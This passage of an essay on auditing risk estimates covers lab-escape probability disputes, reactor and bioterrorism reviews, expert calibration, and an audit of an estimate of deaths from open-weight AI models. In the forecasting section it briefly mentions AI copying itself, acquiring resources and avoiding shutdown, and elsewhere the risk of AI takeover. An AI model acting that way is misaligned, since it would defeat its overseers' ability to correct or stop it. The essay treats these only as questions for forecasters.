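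Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. Across 4,946 runs on three datasets, calling a hypothesis plausible rather than implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Explicit encouragement to hunt for supporting results had a much larger effect, raising the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the most sceptical prompt. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the disagreement is that Miao's agents each had to try a hundred models, which gave a mild preference many chances to affect the result. Someone with six guesses in a spreadsheet can also try a hundred combinations in an afternoon, with no dataset to rule any of them out.

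### Cost forecasts

Unlike the estimates in these experiments, forecasts of building costs can eventually be checked against the true answer. In a 2002 paper, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects, including railways, roads, bridges and tunnels. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28%, and for rail it was 45%. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the actual cost and that forecasters should have learned from them, yet the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that promoters were deliberately understating costs to get their projects approved.

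The pattern is strong evidence of bias but weaker evidence of lying, because sincere optimism would produce it too. Selection could also explain part of it. If governments build the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick ones whose cost forecasts are too low, even if forecasts are right on average.

An overrun of 28% is small compared with an elevenfold error. Builders know roughly what concrete and labour cost, and a bad forecast shows up in the final bill. Most estimates of AI harm have neither well-known inputs nor a final figure to check them against.

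### Nuclear terrorism and laboratory escapes

Righetti's GovAI report warns that experts can reach vastly different conclusions from similar models, and gives nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents as examples. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security, published a model whose illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller replied in 2009 with a list of 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome. Even with a 50% chance of passing each one, an attempt would almost certainly fail:

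0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

If the chance of passing each obstacle were 80%, the overall chance would be about 1 in 87, or 12,000 times higher. Mueller's figure is for a single attempt and Bunn's is for all attempts in a decade, but even 1,000 attempts at Mueller's odds would have only a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once. Mueller also treats the obstacles as unrelated, although a group competent enough to pass ten of them would probably do well on the rest.

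The dispute over laboratories is more revealing because both sides started from the same accident records. Virologists wanted to study bird flu strains that spread through the air between mammals. US records for 2004 to 2010 showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) used this rate to calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one escape.

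For their worst case, they replaced 0.2% with 2.4%, a rate derived from an assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. They also used the top of a 1–30% range for the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic. That gave a 27% chance of a pandemic, which they put near the start of the paper and called "too dangerous to live with". With the 0.2% rate and the bottom of the range, the chance for the same programme is about 0.2%. But they also assumed only one escape, which lowered their worst-case estimate. Allowing for several would raise the 27% to about 51%.

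In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier adjusted the same records for his own laboratory in Rotterdam.

| Fouchier's reason for lowering the risk | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus | 4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
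| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |

Together, these factors divide the risk by about 11 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once in 33 billion years.

Each adjustment has a reason, but its size is much less certain. Fouchier wrote that nobody knew how much safer his cabinets and procedures were, and assumed a factor of at least ten. He also acknowledged that the records include other kinds of laboratory, which makes the accident rate look too low, but he did not adjust for that.

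Several of the adjustments can also fail together. Drugs and quarantine both work only if somebody notices the exposure. If one infection in ten followed an exposure that nobody noticed, the two measures would divide the risk by about 10 rather than 500.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, contrasted Fouchier's rate of one infection per million laboratory-years with the two per thousand in the American records. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, answered that Klotz had not justified any other way of accounting for the safety measures. Both had a point, since the records were weak evidence of the risk at an unusually secure laboratory, and nobody had measured how much the extra security reduced that risk.

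A third estimate appears to contain a slip that overstates the harm. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary of work by two other critics, Lipsitch and Inglesby. It gives a yearly chance of 0.01–0.1% per laboratory of a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Multiplying 0.01% by 2 million gives 200, not 2,000.

Fouchier wanted the research to restart, and he declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Klotz and Sylvester wanted a ban and declared no financial interest. Each side's estimate supported its position, so financial interest cannot be the only thing that influences which inputs people choose.

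### Pressures on forecasters, companies and critics

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of extinction from AI, and they argue that published estimates are probably too high. They write that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that colleagues then reinforce that belief. They also write that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment among people who work on AI safety, and that forecasting attracts people who already worry about such risks.

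Selection can raise a group's estimate without anyone exaggerating. Suppose 10,000 people study a risk from AI, 500 of them conclude that it is above 10%, and only those 500 take jobs in AI safety. A survey of safety staff would then find a median above 10%, although 95% of the people who studied the risk put it at 10% or lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for these effects but don't measure them. The high figures from the 2026 summit of safety leaders fit their account, but they also fit the view that people who study a danger closely learn that it is serious. Their claim about forecasters fits less well with the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters' median was an eighth of the AI experts', though even that lower median could be too high.

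They also suspect that scoring rules push forecasts up, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty. This argument is weaker, because the forecast with the best expected score is also the right number for calculating expected harm. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% gets the best expected score by reporting about 1%, which is half the higher figure and about 100 times the lower one.

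Low estimates of the harm from products already on sale help AI companies avoid lawsuits and regulation, but talk of very powerful future systems can attract investors even when it sounds frightening. Investors gain from low estimates of any harm that might lead to restrictions. High estimates can help campaigners attract attention and donations, and can help lawyers who sue AI companies seek large damages.

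No study appears to have measured how much a wanted conclusion shifts estimates of AI harm. In the chatbot debate, OpenAI and its critics presented the same measurement differently, but neither side changed it. Anthropic also acted against its apparent interest when it raised its earlier rating of the risk from biological weapons.

### Why worried experts and sceptics disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that tested whether discussion would bring people worried about AI and sceptics closer together. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews observed that if the gap came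 from a lack of information or of contact with opposing views, so much exposure to both would have changed more minds.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the sceptics gave 30%. The institute traced much of the dispute to general differences in worldview, such as beliefs about how quickly the world changes and how well societies adapt.

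The two groups' estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of 167. If one person multiplied each of six factors by 1.5 and another divided each by 1.5, their final estimates would differ by a factor of about 130. A sincere general outlook, applied a little at every step, could therefore produce almost the whole gap, though this doesn't show that either group deliberately skewed its numbers.

### When to discount an estimate

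An estimator's motive is a reason to check the inputs, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because the size of a risk doesn't depend on who calculated it. Fouchier had a stake in the research, but he also knew his laboratory better than his critics did. Readers who rejected every estimate from someone with something to gain would have few left, and they would probably notice motives mainly in people they disagreed with. How much a motive could have distorted the result depends on how many inputs the estimator was free to choose. Altman had little room to shade his estimate of 1,500 suicides a week, since both inputs are on public record. When an estimate multiplies two freely chosen inputs, raising each by half makes the result 2.25 times as large.

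One-sided rounding is a reason to give an estimate less weight. Righetti rounded one factor up from 16% to 20%, and six such roundings would multiply a result by 3.8. But he also reported medians where means would have been higher, so his choices don't all favour one answer. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose prices that made their own conclusion harder to reach, which is a reason to trust them more. Fouchier's seven reductions are less suspicious than they look, because his laboratory probably was safer than average. A stronger sign of bias is that he assumed a number when it lowered the risk, but did not correct the accident rate when doing so would have raised it.

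Leaving out benefits doesn't make a harm estimate wrong, but it weakens the case for a restriction. Klotz and Sylvester called the benefits of the flu research highly uncertain, and Fouchier called them substantial. Neither side estimated them, so their calculations couldn't show whether the research was worth its risk.

Inputs that change after an unwelcome result deserve particular suspicion, though the change can have an innocent explanation. The 2010 assessment of the Kansas laboratory implied a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an outbreak within 50 years. Two years later the Department of Homeland Security, which planned to build the laboratory, put the risk at 0.11%, more than 600 times lower. Supporters credited changes to the design, according to KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). The National Research Council examined the new inputs in its *Evaluation of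 the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). It called the revised assessment a "substantial improvement", according to Lab Manager's *DHS Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab Still Technically Inadequate*. But it also found that the very low probabilities relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates", in a passage that Klotz and Sylvester quote. A better design could justify part of the drop, but not the part that came from assuming, without support, that staff would seldom make mistakes.

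## Checks that would make an estimate usable

Reviewers could criticize the error rates that the assessors assumed for the Kansas laboratory because they could see what those rates were. Governments have ordered outside reviews of this kind for half a century. Two of them, on nuclear reactors and on bioterrorism, are useful guides for AI because they dealt with disasters that had almost never happened.

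### What reviewers found in the reactor study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had a reassuring summary, and its press release said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. After complaints from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had praised the study, asked seven specialists with widely differing views on nuclear safety to review it.

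Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues spent 14 months reviewing the Reactor Safety Study's estimates of nuclear accident risk. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), they could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were too narrow. The study's team had little data on many kinds of failure, had not worked out how often a single cause, such as a fire, would disable several safety systems at once, and had used some incorrect statistical methods. The reviewers also found it very hard to follow any calculation through the study, which had made proper peer review nearly impossible.

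In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The commission no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Its staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare designs or types of accident, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

Events soon supported that distinction. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's research and rules did not reflect this. Ten weeks after the policy statement, a stuck valve let coolant escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. One accident can't validate the study's ranking of risks, but anyone who had acted on it would have been preparing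 for this kind of accident.

Others thought the study overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute and concluded that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high. It also estimated that the error bounds were 13 times too small. So critics who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that the study understated the uncertainty.

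### Attackers who react

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of experts gave probabilities for each choice the terrorists would make, such as the target and the pathogen, and computer models estimated the casualties. The department then asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review the method.

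The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical and statistical mistakes in the department's assessment, and models far more detailed than the data could support. In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five members of the review committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) wrote that the spurious detail created an illusion of precision. They objected mainly that the department treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities, like earthquakes.

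An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose experts give a 90% chance that attackers use pathogen A, which would kill 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that they use pathogen B, which would kill 600. The expected toll of an attack is 960 deaths. A vaccine then cuts pathogen A's toll to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 150 and the vaccine saves 810 lives. If the attackers hear about the vaccine and switch to B, the toll is 600 and the vaccine saves only 360.

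DHS (2008) accepted most of the committee's conclusions. It disputed four recommendations and the resulting advice to stop using the assessment for decisions until the department had corrected it. It replied that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that the committee's preferred models assumed attackers who always know which plan would do the most damage. It admitted one mathematical error that had not affected the results, and pointed out that a simpler method had reproduced 75–80% of its priorities. The department was right that real terrorists are not all-knowing. But an official can't use a fixed probability to predict how attackers would respond to a new defence, and the value of the defence depends on that response. The same problem arises with AI, since a terrorist can try another model if one refuses.

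### Hunting for assumptions

Both reviews dealt mostly with technical faults. Sensitivity auditing also covers who chose a model's assumptions and why. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes seven rules for it. Auditors should check whether the mathematics is there to persuade, look for unstated assumptions, and look for uncertainty that the modellers have understated or exaggerated. Modellers should find the assumptions that matter most before their critics do, make their work open to inspection, and check that they are answering the right question. They should also vary all their inputs together, because testing one at a time leaves most combinations untested.

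Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4–0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, in a country with about 110 cases. The auditors found 35 assumptions behind this figure. They then held a workshop where participants, including experts from the institute that had produced the estimate, ranked the assumptions by influence and judged how well evidence supported each one. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support.

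The first assumption on the list was that power lines cause leukaemia. The ministry that ordered the estimate had told the institute to assume this. That is a legitimate way to ask for an upper figure, but people quoting the number can easily leave out the condition. If there were a 20% chance that the link is causal, the expected number of cases would be about 0.09 a year.

*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) applies the rules to several more cases. One is a study that forecast that the world would need 438 million fewer hectares of farmland by 2050, although estimates of today's farmland are uncertain by about 20%. The cases show that auditors can find serious weaknesses in published work, but not that audited estimates are more accurate. Showing that would require cases where the true answer later became known.

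### Testing the experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that compares experts' judgements with true answers. Experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median and a 90% range. Each expert then receives two scores (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). The first measures statistical accuracy, or how often the truth falls where the expert's ranges imply it should. The second measures how informative the ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight in the final answer depends on the product of the two scores.

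An expert whose 90% ranges are well calibrated should miss about two of 20 test questions. One who misses eight is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would miss eight or more only about once in 2,400 tests.

Experts are often overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the method from 2006 to early 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their scores gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally.

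It is less clear how much the weighting helps on new questions. In Cooke and Goossens's review of 45 earlier panels, the weighted answers beat equally weighted ones in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison reused the test questions and scoring formula that had set the weights.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates eight experts and scores them on new questions. Simple performance weights reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. When the simulation tuned the weights to maximise the score on the test questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the advantage on new questions mostly disappeared. With few test questions, it is also hard to tell good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using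 the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Specialists in AI risk could take such tests. The 77 people who forecast the laboratory trial of AI help for novices in effect took one. The virologists expected 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, but only 5% did, so the test would have reduced the weight given to their estimates. It is harder to find questions close enough to the real one. Someone who is good at predicting what novices can do in a laboratory may not be good at judging how many people want to start a pandemic.

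### First attempts for AI

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, which borrows from these traditions. The method has six steps. Modellers choose a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, split it into factors and estimate the harm without AI. Next they pick test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, and ask experts how each factor would change at a given score. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation. The experts give their most likely value and a range, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again, following the IDEA protocol.

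Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Few people know both AI and cybercrime well, so the nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios. For the rest, language models replaced the experts, and one human specialist checked the models' answers for implausible values. In the scenario with human estimates, the models' probabilities were close to the humans'. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models often gave much lower estimates of AI's effect, with less uncertainty.

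Such confidence can lower an estimate without anyone noticing. If the human experts' uncertainty spans a factor of 1,000 and the models' uncertainty spans only a factor of 100, replacing the experts with models cuts the expected damage by more than two thirds, even if the medians agree. Agreement with human experts is also a weak test, because they are often wrong. It would be better to give the language models test questions, as Cooke does with people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) did this with groups of models and found that Cooke's weights helped most when some models in a group were unreliable.

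In a companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probabilities with fixed safety requirements. AI developers can't yet offer comparable guarantees, because nobody can work out an AI model's behaviour from its design. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's advice that risk estimates should inform thresholds but not determine them suits this state of knowledge.

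Carpenter and colleagues want insurance underwriters to price disaster scenarios, and they cite the US government's terrorism insurance programme as a precedent. The programme already sends insurers detailed imaginary attacks and requires them to estimate their losses. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction specified. The instructions that Carpenter and colleagues quote do not require an estimate of the bomb's probability, so the precedent is stronger for estimating the size of a loss than its likelihood. Underwriters also have a reason to be careful when their company will pay for a mistake, and would have less reason if they only filled in a form about AI. The proposal also requires that different people write and price the scenarios, which would still prevent someone who writes a persuasive scenario from also setting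 its probability.

### A short audit

Most back-of-envelope estimates will never get a review panel or a set of test questions. The following checks keep the most useful parts of those practices, and one person could do a first version in a day or two:

1. Publish every input with its source, and label the guesses.
2. Give a distribution, and say whether the headline figure is its mean or its median.
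3. Find the break-even values for the decision in question.
4. Let an opponent choose the inputs, and see whether the decision survives.
5. Count the benefits of whatever the estimate would restrict, and consider other ways to reduce the harm.
6. Write down in advance which findings would change the estimate, and by how much.
7. Set a date for revisiting it.

It helps to calculate break-even values before trying an opponent's inputs, because they show which disagreements matter. RAND, a research organisation, took this approach in October 2025, when it asked what must be true for AI safeguards to repay their cost.

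### Auditing the open-weight estimate

Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open-weight models is a good test of these checks because he stated his counterfactual and some of his reasoning. It only partly passes the check for published inputs. The two inputs he gave, a COVID-sized pandemic and a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in its yearly chance, account for less than half of the total. Both the rise and whatever accounts for the rest are his own judgement. A better version would replace the 0.1 points with separate guesses for how many people would attempt an attack, how many could succeed and how much AI would help them, as Luca Righetti did for bioterrorism in general.

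Greenblatt specifies that his figure is a mean by giving deaths "in expectation", but it still needs a range. Righetti's reviewers typically gave ranges for deaths that spanned a factor of 1,000. If Greenblatt's uncertainty is equally wide and follows a lognormal distribution, a mean of 100,000 deaths implies a median of about 11,000 and a 90% range from 350 to 350,000. In that case, a reader who thinks the most likely order of magnitude is 11,000 doesn't disagree with him.

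The break-even number of deaths depends on the decision. Suppose a government could stop all open release of such models, preventing all the deaths but also losing all the benefits. Published estimates of the yearly benefit of open models run from $25 billion to over $2 trillion. At $10 million a life, the ban breaks even at 2,500 deaths a year with the low estimate and 200,000 with the high one. Greenblatt's figure lies between them, so a better estimate of the benefits would help as much as a better estimate of the deaths.

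Suppose instead that developers could filter hazardous virology out of their training data for $50 million a year, and this would halve the risk. Even if a life is valued at $1 million, filtering breaks even if the risk without it is 100 deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate could be a thousand times too high without changing the decision.

People on opposing sides can use published work to reach very different totals. A sceptic could put the central result of the 2026 laboratory trial into Righetti's model, which raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by only a tenth. A more worried critic could use the forecast of specialists who expected the chance to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI matched expert virologists, and attribute all of that rise to open models.

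| Who chooses the inputs | Rise in yearly chance | Deaths per pandemic | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.015 points | 2.5 million | 375 |
| Greenblatt, lowest reading of his inputs | 0.1 points | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Greenblatt, total | 0.33 points | 30 million | 100,000 |
| Worried critic | 1.2 points | 30 million | 360,000 |

The case for a ban fails this check. At $10 million a life, the deaths the sceptic expects are worth $3.75 billion a year, well below the lowest estimate of the benefits, while those the worried critic expects are worth $3.6 trillion, well above the highest. Filtering does much better. With the sceptic's inputs, it would save about 190 lives a year, which justifies spending $50 million even at $1 million a life. A sceptic could add that terrorists would retrain the models on the missing material, so filtering would remove only a tenth of the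 risk. It would then save about 38 lives a year and be worthwhile only if a life is worth more than $1.3 million. Researchers could test that objection by trying to restore the missing knowledge.

Greenblatt considers alternatives, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, which he thinks could remove most of the risk. If "most" means 80%, a ban introduced after better screening could prevent the remaining 20,000 expected deaths a year. At $1 million a life, preventing them would be worth $20 billion, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the benefits. He also discusses the benefits of openness, but he doesn't put a number on the one that decides his verdict, a lower risk of AI takeover.

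The useful evidence for revising the estimate comes from earlier steps in the chain, because waiting for a pandemic would teach us very little. If the yearly chance really rises by 0.33 percentage points, there is a 97% chance of ten years without such an event, and if the rise is a hundred times smaller, the chance is nearly 100%. Someone could have written in June 2025 that the estimate would fall by half if a trial found that AI made novices less than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks. The 2026 trial tested models from that summer and found a factor of 1.4, but its margin of error reached 2.6, so the rule would also have needed a minimum precision for the trial. A count of people caught trying to make biological weapons with AI help would be evidence about Greenblatt's main uncertainty, the number of slightly competent bioterrorists.

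The estimate also needs revising. It concerns models about as capable as the best of mid-2025, and a year later Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Since people can already download models that capable, comparing a world with them to a world without them no longer helps a decision-maker, who now needs to know how much the next release would add to what is already available.

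| Job | Weight the estimate earns now | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the risk is worth studying | Full | Nothing more needed |
| Ranking risks | Little between different risks, more between safeguards against this one | The same method applied to each risk |
| Triggering a rule | None on its own | Agreement between assessors near the threshold |
| Justifying a burdensome restriction | Very little | Better figures for the benefits and for what the restriction would prevent |

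The estimate works well as a case for research, because even the sceptic's 375 deaths a year would justify some, and Greenblatt names a factor that researchers can investigate. It can't reliably rank deaths from open models against those from other harms, such as suicides caused by chatbots. If chatbots raised their users' suicide risk by 5%, they would cause about 3,600 deaths a year, about ten times the sceptic's figure for open models and a small fraction of Greenblatt's. Comparing safeguards is easier. If screening removes 80% of the risk and filtering 50%, screening prevents more deaths whatever the total is. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the reactor study for such comparisons.

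The estimate would not work as a trigger because the answer depends on the assessor. If a rule applied to any model that adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, the same model would be covered under the worried critic's estimate but not under the sceptic's. A laboratory result would make a better trigger, and estimates like Greenblatt's could help decide where to set it. The estimate gives a little support to a costly restriction because it shows that the harm could be large enough to matter, but it can't justify a ban by itself. Data filtering needs much less support because it costs so little.

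### Objections to auditing

One objection is cost. The review of the bioterrorism assessment cost $450,000, according to Fox News' *Terrorism risk review outdated before release*. That would be an absurd amount to spend on checking a blog post, but it is very little for a decision about open models worth at least $25 billion a year. A review would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-55,000 chance of preventing a mistake of that size. Spending on checks should rise with the estimate's influence on a decision and the amount of money at stake.

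A more serious worry is that an audited number looks more trustworthy than a guess even when the evidence hasn't improved. The reactor study's team received 1,800 pages of comments before they finished, and their summary still misled people. Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that such methods could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns are much rarer than experience alone can prove. That doubt applies more strongly to AI, where there is less experience. An audit also can't find a disaster that nobody has imagined. A partial remedy is to present these doubts alongside the number. The commission ordered its staff to send out the reactor study only together with the critical review, and a company could likewise refuse to quote a risk figure without its range.

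People who pay for an audit may also influence it, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Homeland Security each paid for a review of work they had sponsored and got a harsh one. Lewis wrote that the nuclear commissioners had never tried to influence his group. However, those reviewers did not depend on their sponsors for the next contract, whereas a firm that audits AI companies for a living would. A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the auditors, charging the companies, and publishing the results whether or not the companies like them. Disclosing funding and data also helps. Saeri and colleagues state that an Australian bank funded their survey of AI risks and reviewed its design, and they have published their data so that others can check the results.

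Reviewers have interests of their own. The Department of Homeland Security complained that the bioterrorism committee recommended replacing the department's method with a model the committee's chairman had been promoting at conferences. The model may still have been better. A public reply from the people under review, like the department's, gives readers a chance to judge.

Finally, some decisions can't wait. When the bioterrorism review appeared, the department said it had already added several of the recommendations to its programme, and AI changes much faster than bioterrorism did. Officials can do a rough version of the first three checks in an afternoon and leave the rest until later. They can also prefer reversible steps. A developer can postpone a model's release but can't recall the weights afterwards. On the $25 billion figure, a month without any open models would cost their users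 about $2 billion, and postponing a single model would cost far less. Sometimes even that is impossible, and officials will then act on a number that a week of checking would have overturned. If they set a review date when they act, they at least limit how long the mistake lasts.
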